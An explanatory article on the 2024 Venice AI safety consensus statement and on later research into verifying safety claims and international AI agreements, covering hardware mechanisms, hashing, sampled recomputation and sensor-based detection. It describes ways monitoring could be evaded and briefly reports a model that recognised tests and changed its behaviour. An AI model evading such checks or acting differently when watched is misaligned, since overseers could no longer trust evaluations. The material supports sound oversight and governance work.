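# The 2024 Venice call for independent research on verifying AI safety claims

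## The Venice meeting and what its statement asked for

In September 2024, some thirty scientists and policy experts from China, the United States, Britain, Canada, Singapore and elsewhere signed a short statement on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (the Venice statement). They had met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings between Chinese, Western and other scientists. They asked governments for emergency agreements and for stricter proof of safety from AI companies. They also asked for independent research, funded by many countries, into ways to verify the safety claims of developers and states.

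The statement asked for research on verification because the companies that train powerful models also test them, for instance on whether they will help a user make a pathogen, and publish the results themselves. A government that wants to rely on those results mostly has to take the company's word. If the government then assures a rival state that its companies are acting safely, the rival has to take the government's word as well.

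Verification, in the Venice sense, means checking an AI safety claim using methods that the checker has reason to trust. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities that several Venice signatories helped to plan, uses it to mean assessing whether a system works as specified. A system can pass that kind of test without outsiders being able to confirm that it did.

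### The dialogues before Venice

Diplomats use the term "track II" for meetings like these, where people who do not speak for their governments discuss matters that their governments find hard to discuss. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) drew on research about track II diplomacy to advise the organisers of AI safety meetings. Fynn Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), the nonprofit that runs IDAIS. In a separate brief, IAPS uses "track 1.5" for unofficial meetings that include some government officials. The Venice meeting came close to this, since one signatory held a senior post in a Singaporean government agency. According to ChinaTalk, the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West.

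Four computer scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The participants published their statement on 31 October in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. They asked for compulsory registration of powerful models, outside audits, and "red lines" that would trigger the shutdown of any system that crossed them.

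The group met again in Beijing in March 2024 and set those red lines. A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should have. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five: copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increasing its own power, substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, and consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would do any of these things.

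The red line on deception concerns checking, because test results are worthless if a system can fool its testers. But the Beijing signatories had no means of enforcing any of the five red lines, and the Venice meeting focused on enforcement.

### Three days at the Casa dei Tre Oci

SAIF, then a project of the American research group FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, in a Venetian building owned by the philanthropist Nicolas Berggruen. Tobin, who covered the event for *The New York Times*, dates it to 5–8 September, while the hosts date it to 6–8 September in their press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The release and other accounts describe a three-day programme, so the earlier date may include the day of arrival.

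The scientists spent the first day discussing the nature of the risks and possible responses. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) lists sessions on early-warning thresholds, the new government AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. The statement came out of these talks, and the scientists presented it to a group of policymakers who joined on the second day. The group included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee on AI standards. All three also signed the statement. In the hosts' release, Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements in forming policy, but he gave no example.

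The fullest published list of signatories has 33 names, mostly academics. Geoffrey Hinton, a third Turing Award winner, took part remotely, as did Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat. Heads of institutes also signed, including the director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the executive director of Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Ong Chen Hui, the Singaporean official, was an assistant chief executive of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

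Two signatories worked for companies that build large models. Sam Bowman was a researcher at the American developer Anthropic, and Tang Jie was chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China lists both companies as represented at the meeting, but an employee's signature does not commit the company to anything. No signatory listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google or Meta. Six of the 33 signatories worked for the event's organisers, SAIF, FAR.AI and the Berggruen Institute.

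A second version of the list has only 31 names and lacks those of Zhang and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Zhang very probably signed, since he convened and attended the meeting and his own institute published the text as a joint appeal in which he took part. There is less evidence that Song signed.

### The framing of the statement

The signatories began with the prospect of AI that matches and then surpasses human intelligence. They warned that loss of human control, or malicious use, could be catastrophic for everyone, and that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist. They did not explain how a catastrophe might happen. Futurism's *Loss of human control or malicious use of these AI systems* called them "relatively vague" about the risks, though they proposed plenty of remedies. That criticism is fair if the Venice text is read alone, but the Beijing red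 lines, to which the signatories referred their readers, are much more concrete.

The signatories concluded that AI safety is a "global public good" because the danger is worldwide. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something available to all that one party can use without leaving less for others, such as a stable climate. The paper compares the Venice statement with three other 2024 documents that use the same idea and finds that the statement focuses more narrowly on technical safety measures, verification and preventing catastrophe. The other three give more room to inclusive participation, development or governance in general.

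IDAIS had already used the phrase "global public good" in its 2023 English text. The Chinese text of that year used "common interest" instead, and only the Venice translation used the economists' term. The phrase was also easy to misread. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *AI could soon be beyond our control*, wrote in *Fortune* that governments should think of AI as a global public good. The signatories had written that about AI *safety*, which is a different goal from spreading the technology.

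The statement asked states to treat safety as a separate area of academic and technical cooperation, regardless of the wider competition over AI capabilities. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who was not in Venice, told Tobin that each of the two big powers feared that if it slowed down for safety, the other would "zoom ahead".

### Emergency agreements and safety cases

Under the emergency proposal, each state would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would commit to registering models, disclosing information about them and reporting incidents, and would agree on contingency plans and tripwires, which are conditions that trigger a response fixed in advance. Over time, the international body could set standards for verification methods and use them to make sure that states applied their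 safety rules at home, with access to markets as an incentive. Much of the press coverage focused on this proposal. Tobin led with the call for an international authority and quoted Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who had been in Venice, asking "who are you going to call?" if models began to improve themselves.

The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, puts the burden of proof on developers. It relies on early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that indicate a model may be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing is enough for a model below the threshold, but once a model passes it, the developer would have to give its national authority a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The signatories asked for "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" because,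 they argued, tests alone give only a coarse picture of a model. Outside auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would examine its claims before release, and states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. Monitoring would continue after release, including automatic checks that the assumptions behind the safety case still held.

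Both proposals rely on declarations by states and developers. A state reports that it has registered its models and enforces its rules, and a developer reports that a model failed to do something dangerous when tested. In 2024, anyone deciding whether to believe these reports had few tools for checking them.

### The research proposal, clause by clause

The signatories proposed "Independent Global AI Safety and Verification Research" to develop techniques that would let states rigorously verify safety claims made by developers "and potentially other states". The statement doesn't mention journalists, customers or the public as users of these techniques, although they might benefit from what governments found. The official Chinese translation, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), lacks "potentially" and so treats claims by developers and by other countries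 alike. Later in the text, however, both versions describe checks between states as something for the future.

The signatories wanted "a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds" to pay for the research. They expected it to be independent because the work would be spread across the world and the funds would draw on a wide range of governments and philanthropists. The longer passage on the funds also lists corporations and experts among those who would help to "enable" the research, and Quiroz-Gutierrez took this to mean that corporations would help to pay. That reading is natural, but the developers under examination are corporations too, and the signatories gave no rule for preventing donors from influencing the research.

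The funds were to grow to "a significant fraction" of what the world spends on AI research and development. Gardels, who edits the magazine *Noema* and co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, printed the three proposals there in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. His text matches the official one almost word for word, but it says the funds should eventually reach "a third of AI research and development". He does not explain the difference. Most likely he was working from a draft, and the signatories dropped the figure before release.

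At the first IDAIS meeting, at Ditchley Park, and again in Beijing, participants asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and asked governments for a similar share of theirs. A developer could have met that demand entirely in-house. The Venice statement called for the money to go into common funds and build research capacity outside the companies. That is a much larger request of whoever pays, which may be one reason the statement dropped the figure.

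The funds would support basic safety research and work on verification. In the English text, the funds "would focus on" verification methods in addition to the basic research, while in the Chinese text part of the money is for verification. No version gives a percentage.

The methods had to be "privacy-preserving and secure". An inspector should be able to confirm a result without obtaining the model, the training data or anything else a company or an army would want to keep secret. Few developers, and even fewer states, would let an inspector in without this condition.

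The statement then sets out an order of work. The first task is to let states check a developer's test results and whether the precautions in its safety case are in place. Suppose a company reports that its model refused every request for help with a nerve agent, and that a filter also blocks such requests. A state would want to know that the company tested the same model it sells, that the refusals happened, and that the filter is switched on.

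The same methods might be used between states, but only "in the future". One government could then check that another was holding its developers to the safety assurance framework and verify its declarations of significant training runs. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size, measured in arithmetic operations, roughly indicates how capable the model may be. The signatories did not specify how much such a check should cover. Establishing that a state has made no undeclared runs is far harder than confirming the size of a declared one, and a treaty would probably need both.

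For "comprehensive" verification, which they expected only eventually, the signatories named three kinds of method:

- outside governance, such as independent audits of a developer;
- software, such as audit trails that record what was done with a model;
- hardware, such as mechanisms on AI chips that record, report or limit what the chip is used for.

They did not rank these or claim that any of them was ready. They asked that researchers from different countries develop the methods together and stress-test them by trying hard to defeat them, so that no side would have to trust a tool that only its rival had examined. They closed by arguing that trusted verification had let states commit to international agreements before, despite political tension, and could do so again, though they named no particular agreement.

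The statement omits many details that a finance ministry would want. The signatories gave no sum and no date by which the funds should exist. They proposed no host country or institution, and no governing body to choose projects or settle disputes over results. They wrote only that the international community "should consider" setting up the three processes. The safety assurance framework would give auditors access to a developer's staff, systems and records, but the signatories made no such provision for the researchers who would first have to invent the methods and test them on real models.

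## Why the research was to be independent, global and shared between rivals

The Venice signatories wrote roughly one sentence on why the research should be independent, one on why countries should do it together, and one on why it might lead to treaties. Most of the fuller reasoning comes from papers that other people and a few of the signatories published over the next two years.

### Independence from developers and from rivals

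A developer has an interest in passing its own safety tests, because a bad result can delay a product, though the signatories did not say so. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries. Even when a company invites outside assessors, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The company can influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

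Rival states have a different worry, that a device built to verify AI might also do something else. If American engineers designed a circuit that reports what an AI chip is doing, and Washington asked China to accept it, China would want proof that the circuit does nothing more. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such proof may be extremely difficult to give. Companies guard their chip designs closely, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. American engineers at a university with no ties to the chip industry would face the same problem. China would probably want its own engineers on the project from the start, and the signatories asked for international teams to develop the methods and try to break them.

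The statement treats these two problems as one. It says that global research with a wide range of funders will "ensure" independence, and the hosts' press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, lists "credibility" as a further benefit. Having many funders helps with the first problem, because no single donor can then threaten to close the programme. But the detailed section of the text IDAIS published leaves room for corporate support, though the summary does not. Perhaps the signatories wanted companies to contribute computing time or models instead of cash. They didn't say so, and researchers can come to depend on free computing time just as they can on cash.

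Brundage and colleagues propose rules for auditors that suggest what the Venice funds would have needed. They say payment should not depend on the result, but they think that rule is too weak by itself because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, require a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and stop audit firms from depending on one client. Other industries often cap a single client's share at 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditors might struggle to stay under such a cap because there are so few leading AI developers. Many of the best-qualified people also hold shares in the companies. Gardels argued that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside could counterbalance the companies and governments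 racing ahead with it, but there may not be many people who meet both conditions.

Independent funding also doesn't give anyone access to a model. A well-funded institute with no corporate donors still can't tell whether a company tested the same model it sells unless the company grants it access. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. They sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

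The Venice researchers would have had to develop methods for those levels without any promise of access, so they would have depended on the goodwill of the developers whose claims the methods were meant to test. Researchers who hoped to be given access again would have had some reason to be lenient with those developers.

### Safety research as a public good

Economists define a public good, such as a stable climate, as both non-excludable (open to everyone) and non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others). Blomquist and colleagues contrast it with goods that lack one or both properties. An oil reserve lacks both, which makes it a private good. A satellite network is non-rival because it can serve extra users without reducing service to others, but it is excludable because its owner can shut people out. Ocean fish are non-excludable because anyone can catch them, but they are rival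 because every catch leaves fewer.

The Venice statement calls safety a global public good simply because the risks are global. Blomquist and colleagues make a good argument for public funding that does not appear in the statement. Markets tend to supply too little of a public good. A company that makes its model safer pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who pay it nothing. States are similarly tempted to wait for others to spend.

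That reason applies to safety as an outcome, because if a catastrophe would reach every country, every country benefits from preventing it. It applies less well to the resources needed to produce safety. Computing power, money and skilled researchers are scarce, and their owners can withhold them. The reason applies better to knowledge, since any number of countries can use a published testing method, although patents and trade secrets can restrict it for a time. It may apply best to verification methods, because a state gains little from keeping a method secret if it needs its rival to believe the results.

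Blomquist and colleagues have several doubts about the idea. Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Better tools for understanding how a model works, for example, might improve oversight but also help someone build a more powerful system. They think testing protocols and monitoring tools are fairly easy to separate from capability research, but work on aligning advanced models is much harder to separate. They also worry that calling safety a duty of all humanity could reduce pressure on the few companies and states that create most of the risk. Developing countries may see safety rules as slowing their growth, and companies may invest less in safety research if they have to give the results away. They end the paper with a research agenda and recommend no policy.

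The public-good argument does not establish how many countries need to pay. Blomquist and colleagues point out that a great power may find a public good worth providing alone. They describe some goods as "single best-shot", meaning that one breakthrough can serve everyone, and inventing a verification method seems to fit that description. The United States or China could afford it without help. The reason to involve other countries is that a rival would otherwise be unlikely to trust the result.

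### What rivals could safely share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examined which kinds of safety research states could keep separate from their competition over AI, as the statement asked. The paper is not an independent check on the Venice proposal, because Bengio is a co-author, two other authors worked for SAIF, and it cites the Venice meeting as a source for the idea of cooperating on verification.

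The authors considered four dangers. Joint work could advance risky AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose national secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor. They then compared four areas of research.

| Area | Why rivals might manage to cooperate | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They mostly confirm claims that a developer or state has already made | Partners learn about chips and data centres, or plant backdoors |
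| Shared protocols and standards | They write down what all sides already know | States bend the standards to their own advantage |
| Shared infrastructure | General testing software reveals little | Shared computing power can also train harmful systems |
| Evaluations of models | Tests for false or biased answers involve few secrets | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability can also improve it |

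Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be the less challenging areas for cooperation. A method for proving how much computation went into a training run, for example, would probably not teach anyone how to build a better model. They allowed for exceptions, since mathematical proof techniques could uncover properties of a system that its developers did not know about. They based these judgements on reasoning, not measurement, and did not try to compare the benefits of cooperating in each area.

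Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other foreign country, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Joint academic papers are weak evidence of what a defence ministry would allow.

A defence ministry would worry that verification could leak secrets. Engineers who design a device to check a chip may need to know that chip in detail, and an inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees how its owner protects the building. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and it has damaged inspection regimes before. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security apparatus worked. The treaty banning biological weapons has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have needed to see so much of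 the civilian biotechnology industry.

Bucknall and colleagues reply that partners can limit what they verify. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. To guard against backdoors, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

Limits of this kind should work for a narrow claim such as the size of a training run. They are harder to set for checking a developer's test results, the task that the signatories put first. If a company says that its model refuses to help make a nerve agent, the test questions and model answers may be dangerous to share. Checking that claim requires evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as the harder area. Public development also leaves a gap, because publishing a chip's design does not prove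 that the factory followed it.

### The nuclear-test precedent

The signatories gave no example of trusted verification leading to an agreement. Gardels compared the Venice meeting to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Those conferences are a precedent for the dialogue, but the research proposal more closely resembles the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent twenty years working out how to detect nuclear tests.

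A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, and governments disagreed about whether anyone could verify a complete ban. Sweden proposed a technical group, and the disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in July 1976. Console's *The GSE Story* lists the working papers Sweden had submitted to the conference that March. Most of the group's members were seismologists, and its task was to specify a worldwide monitoring system.

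VERTIC, a London nonprofit that works on treaty verification, says in its brief *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) that there was little or no political interest in a ban at the time, and that the group's research had no connection to any negotiation. The group kept working anyway, and a 1991 progress report to the Conference on Disarmament covers its thirty-second session. When governments later agreed to negotiate a ban, the negotiators' mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, required them to take the group's work into account. The treaty opened for signature in 1996. Its monitoring network is designed to detect explosions above the equivalent of 100 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, according to *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026).

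This history supports the Venice proposal by showing that scientists from rival states can prepare the methods for a treaty long before their governments want one. Ola Dahlman of Sweden, who chaired the group, drew the same lesson. But he also credited the group's formal link to the Geneva conference, which allowed states to commit experts and invest heavily in monitoring stations and trials. The Venice signatories proposed no such link for their funds. States also took part directly in the seismologists' work and paid for much of it, so the case is better evidence for sharing research between rivals than for keeping it independent of governments.

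The treaty also did not result from verification alone. By the end of the 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but the treaty took almost three more decades and has still not entered into force. Harack and colleagues note that states refused to ban chemical weapons until they had solved the problem of verification, yet accepted a ban on biological weapons without solving it, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. If governments come to see AI as vital to their security, they will probably treat it more like chemical weapons.

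The comparison is weakest on the physics. An underground nuclear test shakes the earth, and a foreign seismic station can record it without the tester's permission. A training run produces no comparable signal. Satellites can spot a data centre and its power supply, but Harack and colleagues conclude that a state cannot reliably learn from outside what a rival's computers are doing. Even a cooperative state would find it extremely difficult to prove that it had kept no second copy of some data, and the same applies to a model because it is also a file.

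Nuclear inspectors also had something objective to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 1987 missile treaty under which inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. AI researchers have no test for harmful behaviour that all experts would accept as conclusive. Even in the nuclear field, VERTIC warned that the seismologists' model would be harder to apply to disarmament, where inspectors deal with highly sensitive materials and facilities. Verifying AI is more like verifying disarmament than detecting nuclear tests, because the model to be checked is often what its owner wants to keep secret.

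One answer is to check the hardware. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Baker's argument that verifying AI might become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided states focus on physical inputs such as chips and prepare the methods and institutions early. Counting chips would help one state judge whether another had declared all its large training runs, but it would not show whether a model had refused to help with a nerve agent.

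## Technical research on verification since 2024

Researchers were already working on ways to verify AI agreements when the Venice signatories asked for such work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in August, shortly before the meeting, describes ten ways to catch a state that carries out a forbidden training run or operates an unauthorised data centre. Wasil, Reed and colleagues reviewed earlier papers and interviewed experts, and for each method they gave a precedent from another field and a way to evade it.

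Five of the methods need no permission from the suspected state. A government could search satellite and heat images for data centres, estimate their electricity use, follow chip shipments through customs records, trace large payments, and reward insiders who report violations. Three more need access, because inspectors would visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two need special chips that report their location or any unauthorised use. No method is foolproof. A state could, for instance, hide a data centre's electricity use by building the centre inside a power plant. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggested combining methods, so that one can detect what another misses.

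### Which tools are ready

Two months after Venice, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how the United States and China could verify where each other's AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether a model's test results are authentic. They concluded that most of the ideal tools need years of development, but that inspectors with enough access can often substitute for them. To locate chips, for example, inspectors could count them and install cameras right away. A chip's location could also be verified remotely by timing its replies to servers around the world, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake those replies.

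Researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for chip features of this kind and for devices attached to chips. Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, saves snapshots of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can exchange data with. An enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. A cruder mechanism limits the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might exchange data freely among themselves, while their connection to the outside is fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for them to join a large training run.

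In July 2025, Harack and colleagues asked which kinds of agreement states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They assumed that developers would learn to train large models across many small sites, which makes checking harder. Their main proposal was that states install simple verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre, inspected by both sides, that could analyse the evidence without exposing anyone's secrets.

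The same month, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposed six layers of verification, drawing on 18 expert interviews. One layer uses security features inside chips. Two use devices outside the chips: taps on the network cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

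| Study | Usable at once | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Satellites, customs and financial records, insiders | Chips that report their location or use |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who count chips | Most other methods, often for years; one version of the secure processor in under two |
| Harack and colleagues | Checks on resources that states pool | Checks on data-centre computing, feasible within five years; emergency detection, perhaps |
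| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Chip features, network taps and sensors |

The four studies broadly agree that methods relying on people are available first, but the reliability of these methods is also the hardest to judge. Baker and colleagues point out that a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. All the time estimates are expert judgements that assume strong political support, so the five-year estimate is a guess about a programme that no government had started.

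*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, contains a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, would have been over the limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common NVIDIA AI chip, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Under Article VII, if inspectors could not establish that chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues think this would be technically sufficient with today's tools, but they accept that the political will for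 it does not exist.

The MIRI draft is much stricter than the Venice statement, which would let developers continue if they could make a convincing safety case. It also shows that a treaty could allow more harmless computing if verification tools were better, because a cautious inspector with crude tools has to stop a lot of it.

### Checking a declared training run

These studies suggest a check in four steps. Suppose a state declares that one of its developers trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run would need about 32,000 chips for 90 days.

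Inspectors first count the chips and make sure that none leaves the site. The count gives an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done, and in this case the declared run uses all of it. But the developer could understate how fast its chips worked. If it claimed 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the declared run would appear to use only 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the developer could secretly run another 10²⁵. According to Baker and colleagues, estimating how efficiently a given job should run is an open problem.

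Next, the developer saves the training data and the state of the model at regular intervals, and gives the inspectors a hash of each record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but an altered file produces a different hash, so the developer cannot rewrite its records later without the inspectors being able to tell.

The inspectors then choose segments of the run at random, and a data centre that both sides trust repeats the computation. If 1% of the segments are false, the chance that 300 samples include none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

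The number of samples needed to detect cheating does not depend on the size of the run, but it rises quickly as the share of false segments falls. If only 0.1% of segments were false, 300 samples would find one about a quarter of the time. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 samples would raise the chance to 96%. Small percentages matter in a run this large because, if the segments are equal in size, 1% of the run is 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether.

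Finally, the inspectors look for undeclared sites. Another 32,000 chips elsewhere could carry out an equally large run, and the first three steps would not detect it. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips each might train a model together, and seven such sites would be enough in this example. They recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because few companies make advanced AI chips. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips follows the same logic. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

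Tracking new chips misses those that a state bought earlier or could make itself. Insiders might help find them. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that paid three whistleblowers $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. But those whistleblowers reported a bank to their own government, whereas an engineer in a secret state laboratory would be informing on that government and might have no safe way to contact a foreign inspector.

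### Experiments and prototypes

The recomputation step relies on an honest run producing the same result when repeated. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposed framework for checking training, explains that this fails for whole runs because two runs that start from different random values end with different but equally valid models. Inspectors can avoid this problem by starting from a saved state, but smaller differences remain. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions.

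*OVIG* (2026), another proposed method, therefore accepts small differences up to a limit set by experiment. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also allows a margin when it repeats parts of a computation inside a secure enclosure. If 1% of honest segments still failed the test by accident, 300 samples would produce about three false alarms. A wider margin would reduce these but make cheating harder to detect.

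In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, MIRI researcher Cankaya (2026) tested whether inspectors could do without a margin when checking inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. Repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit, even on separate chips, as long as the chip type, software, number format and division of work stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

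Cankaya then wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip on an ordinary processor, and checked it on a complete pass through a small open model, Qwen 3 4B. An inspector might therefore not need the same chips as the developer. The developer would have to record one extra number per pass, for how many requests each chip handled at once. The result is a pass or fail, at least for inference. Training is still harder, and *OVIG* describes exact replay as difficult in training systems optimised for speed.

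Sensors could catch work that the developer leaves out of its records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The chip sometimes answered requests with a small language model, which was the declared work, sometimes sat idle, and sometimes trained the model. Earlier detectors learned from examples of training, and one caught only 43% of training when it was disguised in a way missing from its examples. Kimpson's detector learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else.

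In a day-long test, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training among the declared requests. The detector caught them all, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson then corrupted the initial recordings that set the detector's alarm threshold. Mixing ninety seconds of training into about 28 minutes of declared work made the detector miss one kind of hidden training entirely. It still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the fault. Who supervises the initial recordings therefore matters as much as the sensor. The experiment used only one chip and did not include an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector.

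Cankaya and colleagues propose a network device that would be installed on the cables connecting a whole data centre to the outside world. It would compute a hash of everything that passes through, so that inspectors could later ask for the data behind any hash. It would also rewrite parts of each message that could carry hidden information. Passive optical splitters would let the developer see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it contained only hashes.

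Under this design, neither side has to trust a processor made by the other, which addresses the suspicion that a rival's chip might do more than the rival claims. The researchers have not built the device, but they estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. The device would prevent the results of secret work from leaving the building by cable, but it could not stop the work itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone walking out with a disk.

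### Checking a test result without revealing the model

Suppose again that a company says its model refuses every request for help with a nerve agent, the kind of claim the Venice signatories wanted states to check first. The company would give inspectors a hash of the model, then load the model into a secure enclosure that runs only code both sides have approved. The inspectors would supply questions the company had not seen. The enclosure would release only the agreed result, such as the number of refusals.

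*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the term "double-blind" for checks in which the inspectors never see the model's inner workings and the company never sees the exact tests. Some NVIDIA chips already have a secure mode that hides code and data from the computer's owner. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of such checks to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Harack and colleagues propose also housing the computers in a shared data centre, in a building that both sides have inspected.

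Inspectors would also have to confirm that customers receive the model that passed. They could take a random sample of the company's recorded replies to customers and repeat them in the enclosure, using the exact method that Cankaya tested. A different model would probably give different numbers. If the company also relied on a filter to block dangerous requests, an answer to a request the filter should have blocked would suggest it was off. Inspectors would need complete records of the company's traffic, which the proposed network device would supply.

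Even a perfect check of this kind would confirm only how the model behaved during the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models now recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. The evaluation company Apollo Research found so much of this awareness in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of how the model would otherwise behave. Replaying real conversations might help, since the model would have been answering actual customers, but very few of those conversations involve dangerous subjects such as nerve agents.

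### The Singapore reports and the links to Venice

The two Singapore reports list research priorities agreed at meetings that the Singaporean government organised in April 2025 and May 2026. Both use "verification" in the narrow engineering sense, so most of their priorities for verification in the Venice sense appear under other headings. The 2025 report presents hardware-enabled mechanisms mainly as a way for the owners of computers to know what others run on them. It also suggests that the mechanisms could block unauthorised work and might one day help verify international agreements.

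The 2026 report gives international checks a much more central place. It describes hardware that could produce evidence for regulators, auditors and other parties to an agreement without exposing company secrets, and it cites both Harack and Baker. It also lists this hardware among the areas where rivals have a shared interest. Its passage on these mechanisms covers using them for reporting but not for blocking. This narrower use may make the mechanisms easier for states to accept, and Baker and colleagues had urged caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules.

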